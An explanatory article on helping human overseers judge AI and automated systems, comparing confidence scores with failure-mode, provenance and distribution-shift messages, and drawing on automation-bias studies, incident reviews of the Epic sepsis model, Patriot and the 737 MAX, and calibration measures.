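# Telling Human Overseers How an AI System Fails, Not Just How Confident It Is

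## What an overseer has to decide, and what a system can tell them

Human oversight of an AI system usually means that a person sees the system's answer before it takes effect and can stop it. For example, a radiologist reviews the finding a program has attached to an X-ray, or an airport screener decides whether to open a bag an algorithm has marked. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Oversight works only if the person can tell which answers to stop, and most systems offer little help with that beyond a single number for their confidence in the answer.

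Designers could show other things, such as the conditions under which the system goes wrong, where its data came from, or whether the present case resembles the ones its developers tested it on. Experiments can settle, at least in part, whether this information helps people oversee the system better, but the answer depends a good deal on what those people can do with it.

### Accept, override or investigate

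On each case, the overseer, who checks the system's answer, can accept it, override it with their own, or investigate before deciding. Investigating can mean reading the image from scratch, pulling up last year's scan, asking a colleague, or ordering a better test. This takes time, and an overseer who investigated every case would be doing the work that the hospital bought the system to do.

So the overseer has to choose which of the system's answers to doubt. Ideally, they accept the answers that are right and reject the ones that are wrong, which researchers call appropriate reliance. Accepting wrong answers is overreliance, and rejecting right ones is underreliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how experimenters measure this, adds that the person must be able to tell good advice from bad and act on the difference. Someone who follows a very accurate system on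 every case will score well, but the review does not count this as appropriate reliance because the person is merely complying.

### Four messages on one X-ray

Suppose a radiographer takes a chest X-ray at the bedside with a portable scanner the hospital acquired last month. The software's answer is "no pneumothorax", meaning no air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. The four messages below are invented examples of what a designer could print beside that answer.

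| Kind of message | As it would read on this X-ray | What the radiologist still has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score: one number or label for how likely the answer is to be right | "Confidence: 90%" | A view on whether 90% holds for this particular image |
| Failure mode: a describable condition under which the system errs more often, or errs in a particular way | "On images from portable scanners, this system is wrong about three times in ten" | The observation that this image came from a portable scanner |
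| Input provenance: where the data came from, how old they are, and what was missing, estimated or altered | "Portable scanner, patient lying down, 03:40. No earlier image on file" | The knowledge that portable scanners give this system trouble |
| Shift warning: notice that the case differs from those behind the system's design and testing | "This image is unlike those in the system's training and test sets" | A judgment on whether the difference makes an error more likely |

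The four differ most in the right-hand column. A confidence score is attached to the answer and requires no further work, which is its main attraction. Each of the others requires the radiologist to make an inference, which a busy person may not do. A provenance note is the most demanding, because even an accurate one won't help someone who doesn't know that the scanner matters.

The three alternatives could give an overseer a reason to treat one part of the system's work differently from another, which a general reputation for accuracy cannot. In *Trust in automation*, a review that designers of such systems still draw on, Lee and See (2004) use the term functional specificity for the degree to which a person's trust attaches to a particular function or mode of a machine rather than to the machine as a whole. They also distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behavior. A radiologist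 may come to trust the software less on portable scans but still accept its answers at four in the morning with thirty images waiting.

### Automation bias

Overseers bring automation bias to these messages, which can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, an overseer follows the machine's wrong advice, either without checking it against other evidence or despite evidence that contradicts it. In an error of omission, the overseer misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm.

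*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the classic demonstration of both, a simulated-flight experiment that Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes in full. Eighty students each flew eight short flights on a computer. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed one button when their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and pressed another when a gauge entered the red. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six, and on six others it recommended something that the gauges or the map contradicted. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could err in both ways and that the other instruments were always accurate.

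Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations; one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six. The aided group still gave more correct responses overall, 88.67 against 83.68. By these figures, the aid led to about eleven more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about six fewer on the twelve it did not.

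Publishing a better reliability figure may not solve this problem, because the students did not overrate the aid. Afterwards they put its reliability at about 82%, when it had been 94% both for announcing events and for recommending the right response. They followed it into wrong answers anyway, and their general opinion of the aid gave them no way of knowing which recommendation to doubt.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to critically evaluate their output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside the usual references. The researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of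 the six cases for half the physicians, and left the recommendations unaltered for the other half. Three reviewers who did not know which group each physician was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. The average score was 84.9% in the group with unaltered recommendations and 73.3% in the group with planted errors, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians chose the right leading diagnosis in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively.

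Only half of the cases contained an error, so the loss on those cases was presumably about twice the average. Participants did not have to look at the advice, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of them did. The trial compared flawed advice with sound advice, so it measures the harm from the errors but does not show whether these physicians would have done better without ChatGPT.

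Experience gives only limited protection against wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer, with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers graded 79.7% of the films correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Both drops are large, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the system was simulated, so the study shows how readers respond to advice they believe is algorithmic, not to a tool in use. The study also compares films with good suggestions to films with bad ones, without unaided readings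 as a baseline.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in images, first alone and then with AI support, so each expert's later answer could be compared with their earlier one. Support improved performance overall, but it also produced a 7% rate of automation bias in the strictest sense, where an expert abandons a correct judgment for incorrect advice. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it seemed to make them more severe. The 7% rate differs greatly from the collapse among the inexperienced mammogram readers, partly because of how the researchers count automation bias.

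Omission has had less attention, perhaps because a missing alert is harder to study than advice. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten readers from the British breast screening program, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed a set of mammograms unaided, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious regions. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives the results for 60 cases, including 14 cancers that the tool failed to mark. On those 14, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool, and their eyes settled on the images slightly less often and for slightly less time. On 14 cases with false marks, the readers correctly cleared more with the tool (39%) than unaided (21%).

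The study was a pilot with ten people and a set of cases with unusually many errors. Still, the asymmetry affects where all four messages should appear. If a designer prints the warning next to each mark, readers will see it where the tool has found something, but not at a tumor it left unmarked. A message meant to prevent omissions has to appear when the system has raised no alarm.

### Why too much following and too little need different remedies

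People can also rely on a system too little, and when the system is accurate this can do more harm than automation bias, which is relying on it too much. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* gathers studies from medical diagnosis, baggage screening and face matching in which a person working with an accurate system did worse than the system would have done alone. The article suggests this happens because people want to contribute something when they carry the responsibility, underestimate the machine even after seeing its accuracy figures, and forgive human advisers more readily. In August 2026, Medical Economics reported on an essay that makes a similar case for medicine and describes highly trained experts as the most distrustful of algorithms.

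An overseer who relies too much on a system needs a reason to stop at a particular answer, while one who relies too little needs a reason to let answers through. A blanket instruction to be skeptical helps the first but harms the second, and a blanket assurance that the system is excellent does the reverse. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows how closely overreliance and underreliance are tied. The AI in this experiment was right on 75% of trials. Participants overrode it on 30.5% of trials, and about two thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. They would have been right on 75% of trials if they had always followed the AI, but they relied on it appropriately on about 64%. Richer displays changed how often people followed the AI but not how well they told good advice from bad. From one display to another, acceptance of correct advice rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, while rejection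 of incorrect advice fell from 43.8% to 35.4%.

Even for overreliance alone, the remedy depends on the cause. Alberdi (2009) objects to the word "overreliance" because it suggests a fault of attitude and leads managers to order more training, when several different mechanisms may cause the error. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* separates people who follow the machine without looking at readily available contrary evidence from people who know of that evidence but follow the machine anyway. Putting the evidence on the screen might help people who never looked at it, but it is hard to see how it would help those who already knew of it.

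Tested remedies have had the mixed results this would lead one to expect. In a follow-up experiment with 144 students, Skitka found that teaching people about both kinds of error cut commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not reduce omission errors. Adding the word "Verify" to every recommendation or adding a second crew member had no effect on either kind. Explaining the model's predictions does not reliably help either. *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) tested explanations with clinicians who judged written cases of acute respiratory failure. Predictions from a standard model, shown with explanations, raised their accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. Predictions from a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not reduce that loss.

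A 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, had a more encouraging result. In it, 72 physicians worked through six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the cases again contained planted errors. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a colored rating that combined the verdicts of three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The rating may well have worked because, unlike the word "Verify", it varied from case to case. But the trial tested the two cues together, so it can't separate their effects. With errors in half of the cases, almost anything that made the physicians warier would also have raised their scores. The same cues could do harm beside a system that errs one time in twenty.

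### A thousand scans

Suppose the hospital's software reads 1,000 chest scans. It reads 760 of the 800 ordinary scans correctly (95%), and 140 of the 200 scans from the new portable scanner (70%). Its overall accuracy is therefore 90%, and it displays 90% confidence on every scan. This figure has good calibration because it matches the overall accuracy. But it is the same for every scan, so it has no discrimination, meaning it doesn't show which scans the software is more likely to get wrong. A radiologist working alone is right on 85% of both kinds of scan.

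| What the radiologist does | Ordinary scans right (of 800) | Portable scans right (of 200) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every answer | 760 | 140 | 900 |
| Reads every scan alone | 680 | 170 | 850 |
| Accepts on ordinary scans, reads the portable ones alone | 760 | 170 | 930 |

The same arithmetic applies to any group of *n* cases. Suppose the system is right with frequency *s* on those cases, and the overseer's best alternative, whether reading alone or ordering another test, is right with frequency *r*. If the overseer uses the alternative instead of accepting the system's answers, the expected number of right answers changes by *n*(*r* − *s*). That change is 200 × (0.85 − 0.70) = 30 for the portable scans and 800 × (0.85 − 0.95) = −80 for the ordinary scans.

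A message therefore helps only if it changes the right decisions and the overseer has something better to do than accept the system's answer. Even a true message can fail either condition. Suppose a warning about portable scanners makes the radiologist nervous about the software in general, so she reads all 200 portable scans herself and 300 of the ordinary ones too. Reading those 300 herself produces 30 fewer right answers, which brings the total back to 900. Or suppose portable images are so poor that she, too, is right on only 70% of them. Then the warning identifies the right scans but doesn't help unless she can order a sharper image. And if she was already reading every portable scan herself, the warning doesn't change any decisions.

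A total above 930 is also possible. Forty of the remaining errors are among the ordinary scans, where a message about scanners won't help the radiologist find them. The radiologist also has to read 200 scans to gain the extra 30 right answers, or about seven scans for each one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what a wrong answer does to the patient and on what else the radiologist would have done with the time.

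## What incident reviews show overseers were not told

In the thousand-scan example, the designer already knew that portable scanners caused the errors. Real designers have to find such facts, and reviews of past failures are a sensible place to start. Investigators reconstruct what the people at the screen saw and compare it with what engineers and managers knew at the time. Anything the engineers knew that the screen didn't show is a candidate for the display.

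### A sepsis score that echoed the doctors

Epic Systems, whose records software runs in more than half of US hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection and a leading cause of death among hospital patients. The model calculated a risk score from a patient's record every 15 minutes, and staff could receive an alert when the score crossed a threshold.

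In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis model on nearly 40,000 stays at the university's own hospital. Epic's information sheet gave an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers got 0.63. This standard measure of a risk score is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported that, with a threshold in Epic's recommended range, the model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of everyone admitted. Only 12% of the patients with an alert had sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, so staff would have had to examine eight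 to find one. Only 7% of the sepsis patients were both flagged by the model and not given antibiotics in time by their doctors.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, traced the gap to how Epic defined its target. The developers counted every case hospitals billed as sepsis, and they dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or lab work. The Michigan team discarded any score that came after a clinician had acted. Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong, since the two sides disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it starts. But a physician reading the score would want to know which definition it was based on.

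The model also used antibiotics as an input. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the likely reasons for its poor results. A doctor who suspected sepsis and ordered antibiotics could see the score rise and take this as a second opinion, when the rise partly reflected her own suspicion. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024) reports that the model did no better than chance when researchers used only data from before any treatment or test.

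A confidence score would probably not have helped. The sepsis score was already close to one, since it was a single number for how likely the patient was to have sepsis. A second number for the model's certainty, computed from the same records and the same definition of sepsis, would probably have risen with the antibiotics order too. A note on the score's inputs, such as "this score includes your antibiotics order of 14:10", would at least have let the doctor discount the score.

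The model's accuracy also depended on the hospital. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients who had several conditions at once, and more cancer patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* collects areas under the curve from outside tests, which range from 0.47 to 0.83. A hospital could know its own mix of patients, but the score didn't show that this mix affected the model's accuracy.

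Epic released a much better second version in 2022. Wong and colleagues evaluated it on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays at four US health systems, each of which had first tuned the model on its own records. The area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the new version beat the old one at every site. But the threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. With those thresholds, a patient who scored 30 would set off an alert at Michigan but not at Emory, so a doctor who moved from one to the other would have to relearn what the score meant.

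The developer of the second version has already said that its scores are unreliable in the first hour of care unless a blood count is available. At Michigan, 30% of the patients with sepsis met the criteria in that hour. A nurse could easily take a blank or low score during that time as reassurance. It would be easy to add the line "No reliable score until the blood count is back," so the nurse would know which test to follow up on.

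### What the Patriot crew could see

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. US units fired it in 11 engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Hawley (2007) writes in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an Army Research Laboratory study, that nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles. The other two destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

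According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the crew that fired on the Tornado saw a symbol on their display for an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes in on a radar, coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They fired in self-defense, as their rules allowed. Had they waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The Ministry says they had about a minute to decide, whereas Hawley says they had under ten seconds.

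The symbol was wrong because the criteria behind it were very broad. They covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado descending toward its base in Kuwait met them. A series of operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot could misclassify what it was tracking. According to Hawley, operator training and procedures never included this information.

The missing reply was also weaker evidence than it looked. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display, so its crew didn't know it wasn't replying. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for the unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The encrypted mode had performed poorly in many exercises, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense. "No reply" could therefore mean an enemy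 missile, a broken transponder or a failed query, and the Patriot crew had no way to tell which.

The battery also had little outside help. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio relay through another battery. Crews elsewhere were finding reasons to doubt their displays. A reporter embedded with Patriot units told CBS News that operators' screens showed missiles that did not exist and labeled American aircraft as incoming missiles.

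A distribution shift was behind all this. The Defense Science Board describes a largely automatic system whose operators were trained to trust its software. This approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but the war instead involved nine ballistic missile engagements amid some 41,000 coalition flights.

A confidence score would probably have made things worse, because the Tornado met every criterion for a missile and would have scored high. The crew lacked a warning about the criteria, such as "a friendly aircraft descending with a dead transponder can look like this," and a notice that some IFF codes were missing. Accounts differ on how long the crew had to act. In a minute, they could have used this information to call the next battery or hold fire and watch the track, but if they had only ten seconds, they would have needed to learn it in training.

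### The 737 MAX and an alert that stayed dark

In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) automatically pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS acted without first giving the pilots a recommendation to accept or reject, so they could only counter the movement once it had begun. The crashes therefore provide little evidence about how people weigh a machine's advice, but a lot about what people need to know about its inputs.

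The sensor measures the angle at which the wing meets the air, called the angle of attack. The airplane has one on each side, but MCAS relied on only one. Indonesian investigators listed this reliance among nine contributing factors in the first crash, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019). Both crashes involved faulty data from these sensors. The flight manual and crew training did not cover MCAS, according to PBS's *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds*.

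Boeing had designed an alert for this kind of fault. It was supposed to light up when the left and right sensors differed by more than 10 degrees. According to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's 2020 final report on the airplane, a supplier's 2015 fix for an unrelated display problem meant that the alert worked only on airplanes with an optional angle-of-attack indicator, fewer than 20% of them. Boeing tested and accepted the change without noticing this side effect.

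Boeing discovered the defect in August 2017, decided to postpone the repair until 2020, and did not tell the airlines or the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). That October, an employee wrote that pilots should get a bulletin "to let them know what they may be missing," but Boeing never sent one. A manual it supplied to Lion Air in August 2018 still showed a working alert. Ten weeks later, a Lion Air jet crashed, killing 189 people.

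This was worse than having no alert, because a pilot who believed the manual would assume the sensors agreed whenever no alert appeared. Students in the flight experiment made errors of omission in the same situation, but here nobody had warned the pilots that the aid could fail to alert them. Designers who add a warning light should also plan how users will learn that it is out of service.

A confidence figure computed from one sensor would have been as wrong as the sensor. The airplane already carried two sensors, and comparing their readings would not have required a confidence estimate.

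A working alert may not have prevented the crashes. Boeing and the FAA both said it was not critical to safety, and Boeing added that it did not require any specific action from the crew. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the pilots in both crashes faced many alarms at once, according to Good Morning America. They might have missed one more. But Boeing acknowledged that the alert would help a crew understand the effects of a failed sensor. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that Indonesian investigators also noted that, without the alert, the crew could not document that the sensor was miscalibrated. The Lion Air airplane had been having problems for days before it crashed, so a mechanic on the ground may have been the person best placed to use the alert.

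### What the regulator's reports count

Detailed accident reviews can't show how common each kind of failure is. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of adverse events with medical devices, which ought to help. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 943 such reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 devices that use machine learning. Of the 943 reports, 857 described malfunctions, 84 injuries and two deaths. In both deaths, the person who filed the report said the device was not involved.

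Two types of product account for 594 of the 943 reports: laboratory systems that identify microbes (319) and blood glucose meters for home use (275). Most of the reports on the laboratory systems concern misidentified microbes, and many seem to come from gaps in the library of known profiles that the system compares samples against. A laboratory could be told in advance which species are not in the library.

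Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted devices instead of reports. They combined the American reports with safety notices from 18 European countries, covering 903 devices, 43 of which had been recalled. The table shows some of their categories, and one device can appear in several rows.

| Type of problem | Devices with that problem | Of those, recalled |
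|---|---|---|
| Computer software | 38 | 11 |
| Usage | 31 | 12 |
| Output | 26 | 10 |
| Insufficient information to classify | 18 | 9 |
| Human-device interface | 7 | 4 |

A "usage" problem means that people did not use the device as the manufacturer expected. Devices with this problem had about 3.3 times the recall rate of others after adjustment for other characteristics, though the 95% credible interval runs from 0.97 to 10.71. This fits the idea that users often lack information about when a device works. But the category includes both users who never received that information and users who had it and still used the device that way.

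The counts are even less useful for detecting distribution shift. Babic and colleagues point out that when a device performs poorly on patients unlike those in its training data, the regulator's idea of a "malfunction" does not capture the problem well. The event's location, which might reveal such a pattern, was missing from all 943 reports, and the date from 32%. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) reviewed 429 reports and found that 108 were potentially related to the machine learning and another 148 contained too little information to tell.

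### When the warning existed and nobody acted on it

The three main cases can be sorted by what went wrong with the information. Most of them belong in more than one row.

| Cause | Sepsis model, first version | Patriot, 2003 | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstated failure mode | Weak before doctors begin treatment | Takes some descending aircraft for missiles | MCAS acts on a false sensor reading |
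| Bad or single-source input | Billing codes in place of diagnoses | Failed IFF exchange | One angle-of-attack sensor |
| Distribution shift | Hospitals with sicker patients | Few missiles, thousands of friendly flights | Not a main cause |
| Information given but ignored | Published tests, from 2021 | Results of tests and exercises | Possibly, among many alarms |

The last row matters to a designer because adding information to the display may not help. Home heart monitors are the clearest example involving the user of a device. Macquarie University's *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* reports that some people had a heart attack while their monitor showed a normal rhythm, and that some of them delayed getting help because of it. The monitors could not detect heart attacks and were not approved for that use. This limit was on record, but these people acted on the word "normal."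 The obvious fix is to put the limit beside that word: "This device cannot detect a heart attack. If you have chest pain, call an ambulance."

In other cases, managers ignored the information. More than 100 health care organizations were still using the first sepsis model in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study. Some may have tested it on their own patients and been satisfied, but Wong and colleagues note that hospitals commonly adopt such tools without testing the tools themselves. The Defense Science Board said it was puzzled that the weakness in IFF had never attracted enough support for a proper fix.

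Hawley's team later observed a test of new Patriot software that the Army had developed partly in response to the shootdowns. Simulated friendly-fire incidents were still frequent. The team made a strong case that control and training needed improvement, and the training school made some progress. But the people requesting the software's release mostly ignored the problems with human performance, and changing the crew's display would not have fixed that.

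### How far to trust a review of a failure

Investigators write these reviews because something went wrong, so the cases are a badly skewed sample. Patriot's error rate also depends heavily on the denominator. Two wrong engagements out of 11 is 18%, which Hawley's study calls unacceptable, while two aircraft lost in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000. The Defense Science Board also reported that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and that none of them did any damage. A message that made crews hesitate might have saved the Tornado but let one of those missiles through, and investigators can't weigh that tradeoff by reviewing the Tornado alone.

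When a nurse dismisses a false alarm or a doctor catches a wrong reading, usually nobody files a report. In the study behind the heart-monitor cases, only 4% of 266 events were near misses that someone had intervened to stop. Events are also heavily under-reported to the FDA's database, which doesn't track how often people use each device. *Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters* describes these limits for a different kind of product. Babic and colleagues suggest that the two most-reported products may have the most reports because their makers are more diligent about reporting.

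Incident reviews are also written with hindsight. An investigator knows which fact turned out to matter, but before the accident that fact was one of hundreds. If designers added a warning for every fact that some review has singled out, the cockpit would be full of alarms. Hawley says his team tried to guard against hindsight by not judging earlier work by later standards.

Checking dates partly guards against hindsight. The Patriot test results and Boeing's August 2017 discovery both came before the accidents, so someone could have passed them on. After the accident, the British board judged that the missile criteria should have been much tighter, a view that is easier to hold once a Tornado has met those criteria. Designers can reasonably give more weight to facts recorded before an accident.

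The Michigan sepsis study avoids much of the trouble because it covered every eligible stay over about ten months rather than starting from a failure. It included the thousands of stays in which the model correctly gave no alert, so the researchers could calculate how many cases the model missed and how many of its alerts were wrong. They still had to decide afterward which patients had had sepsis and when it began. Their figures describe the model's performance, so they don't show whether doctors would have made better decisions if the screen had shown where the score came from.

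## Deciding whether a confidence number is good enough

A confidence number would have helped little in the sepsis, Patriot and 737 MAX cases. But people investigated those systems because they had failed, and a number may serve an overseer well in ordinary use. Most systems can already produce one, so before building anything to supplement it, a designer should find out how good the number is and whether people who see it make better decisions.

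### Measuring a confidence score

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right at that confidence. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on 100 days, it should rain on about 80 of them. Discrimination is how well a confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones. A score can be good on either measure without being good on the other.

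The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, an engineer takes past cases with known answers and sorts them into bins by stated confidence. In each bin the engineer finds the gap between the stated confidence and the share of right answers, then averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more cases:

ECE = Σ (*n*<sub>b</sub> / *n*) × |*a*<sub>b</sub> − *c*<sub>b</sub>|

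Here *n*<sub>b</sub> is the number of cases in bin *b*, *n* is the total number of cases, *a*<sub>b</sub> is the share of right answers in the bin, and *c*<sub>b</sub> is the average stated confidence there. A perfectly calibrated score has an ECE of zero.

Suppose the hospital's chest X-ray software displayed 99% confidence on the 800 ordinary scans and 90% on the 200 portable ones. It is right on 95% of the ordinary scans and 70% of the portable ones.

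| Stated confidence | Scans | Right answers | Share right | Gap | Gap × share of all scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 800 | 760 | 95% | 4 points | 3.2 points |
| 90% | 200 | 140 | 70% | 20 points | 4.0 points |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | | ECE = 7.2 points |

The ECE of 7.2 points understates the calibration error on portable scans, because they are only a fifth of the total. Some researchers therefore also report the gap in the worst bin, which is 20 points here.

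Researchers often measure discrimination with the area under the curve (AUC). In the sepsis study, the AUC compared sick patients with healthy ones, but here it compares the system's right answers with its wrong ones. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. At 0.5, the score doesn't help find errors. A vendor could quote either AUC, so a buyer should ask which it is.

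The next table applies both measures to four scores the same software could display. For the last column, we assume that the radiologist takes each score at face value. She is right on 85% of scans when she works alone, so she accepts the software's answer if the score is above 85% and otherwise reads the scan herself.

| Displayed on ordinary / portable scans | ECE | AUC | Total right (of 1,000) |
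|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 90% | 0 | 0.50 | 900 |
| 95% / 70% | 0 | 0.72 | 930 |
| 99% / 90% | 7.2 points | 0.72 | 900 |
| 70% / 95% | 25 points | 0.28 | 820 |

Showing 70% confidence for scans from portable scanners and 95% for the rest is as well calibrated as showing 90% for every scan. But the separate scores are as useful as a warning about portable scanners, even if nobody at the hospital knows that the scanner is the cause. So an ECE of zero does not by itself make a confidence score good enough.

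The third score discriminates as well as the second but gains nothing, because the 90% it shows for portable scans is above the radiologist's own 85%. If the software had shown 80% for those scans, it would still have been ten points too high, but she would have read them herself and reached 930. Miscalibration does the most harm when it moves a score past the point where the overseer would change her decision.

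Poor calibration is also easier to fix than poor discrimination. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict rain, then adjusted its scores with isotonic regression, which maps raw scores onto the frequencies seen in past cases without reversing their order. The ECE fell from 8.9 points to 0.8, while accuracy stayed just under 80%. Such adjustments leave the ranking of cases almost unchanged, so they can't make up for poor discrimination. Improving discrimination typically requires changing the model's design or training, according to *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025).

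A calibrated score can have almost no discrimination. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) recalibrated the confidence of GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI language model, on questions that ranged from graduate-level science to spotting deception. They then replaced its answer with a human one wherever the scores favored doing so. The model alone was right on 68.9% of 952 test questions, and the best combination was right on 69.3%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance in this study. On the deception questions, every confidence measure they tried had an AUC of about 0.50. The possible gain from a better score was also limited, because the model was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of questions.

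### Three reasons for the same 70%

Suppose the software displays 70% confidence on one chest X-ray. The image may be ambiguous, with a faint line that two experienced radiologists would read differently. It may be unfamiliar, because the patient has a type of implant that was not in the training images. Or it may be of poor quality, blurred because the patient moved.

A radiologist would want to respond differently to each image. If the image is ambiguous, she might order a CT scan or ask a colleague, since rereading it herself may not settle much. The image with the unfamiliar implant might be easy for her because she has seen many like it, and she can override the software. The blurred image needs retaking. She can learn from the confidence number alone that something may be wrong, but not which of these to do, and her own reading is a good substitute for the software's only in the case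 of the implant.

Knowing why a confidence score is low matters less if the overseer has just one alternative. An online moderator who can only read a post or let it through doesn't need to know the reason. The reason matters a good deal in a hospital, where the alternatives differ in cost and some expose the patient to more radiation.

The 70% is also only as reliable as the model's ability to detect which images are difficult for it. An ambiguous image tends to lower the score because the model was trained on similar images with different answers, but an unfamiliar image may not lower it at all. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) note in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* that learning algorithms tend to fail when test cases differ from training cases, and that deep neural networks often give high confidence even when they are inaccurate.

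### Calibration on last year's cases

Calibration depends on the cases as well as the system, so a system can become miscalibrated when only the cases change. Suppose the hospital buys more portable scanners, and they now produce 600 of every 1,000 scans. The software is as accurate as before on each kind, so it gets 380 of the 400 ordinary scans right and 420 of the 600 portable ones, or 800 in all. A display of 90% on every scan, which was perfectly calibrated last year, is now ten points too high.

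The score that displays 95% and 70% stays calibrated after this change because it already separates the two kinds of scan, but it would become miscalibrated if the software's accuracy changed within one kind. If new settings on the ordinary scanners cut the software's accuracy there from 95% to 80%, the display would still read 95%, and the radiologist would keep accepting answers she could have improved. Recalibrating on last year's scans would not help, because those scans were taken with the old settings.

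To catch this, the hospital has to keep checking a fair number of the software's answers against the truth. If the software is right on 70% of a sample of 200 portable scans, its true accuracy is probably within about six points of that. With only 20 scans, the margin is about 20 points, which is too wide to tell the software's accuracy from the radiologist's. Published figures can be just as imprecise. Cao and colleagues reduced the ECE of a skin cancer model from 0.11 to 0.06, but they measured this on 50 images sorted into ten bins, an average of five images per bin.

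A hospital that relies on a vendor's ECE should therefore ask which patients and machines it was measured on, and when. It should also ask for a separate ECE for each group of cases it has reason to worry about. The overall ECE can be near zero even if the software is overconfident on one group and underconfident on another, because the errors can cancel out in bins that contain cases from both groups.

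### What people do with the number

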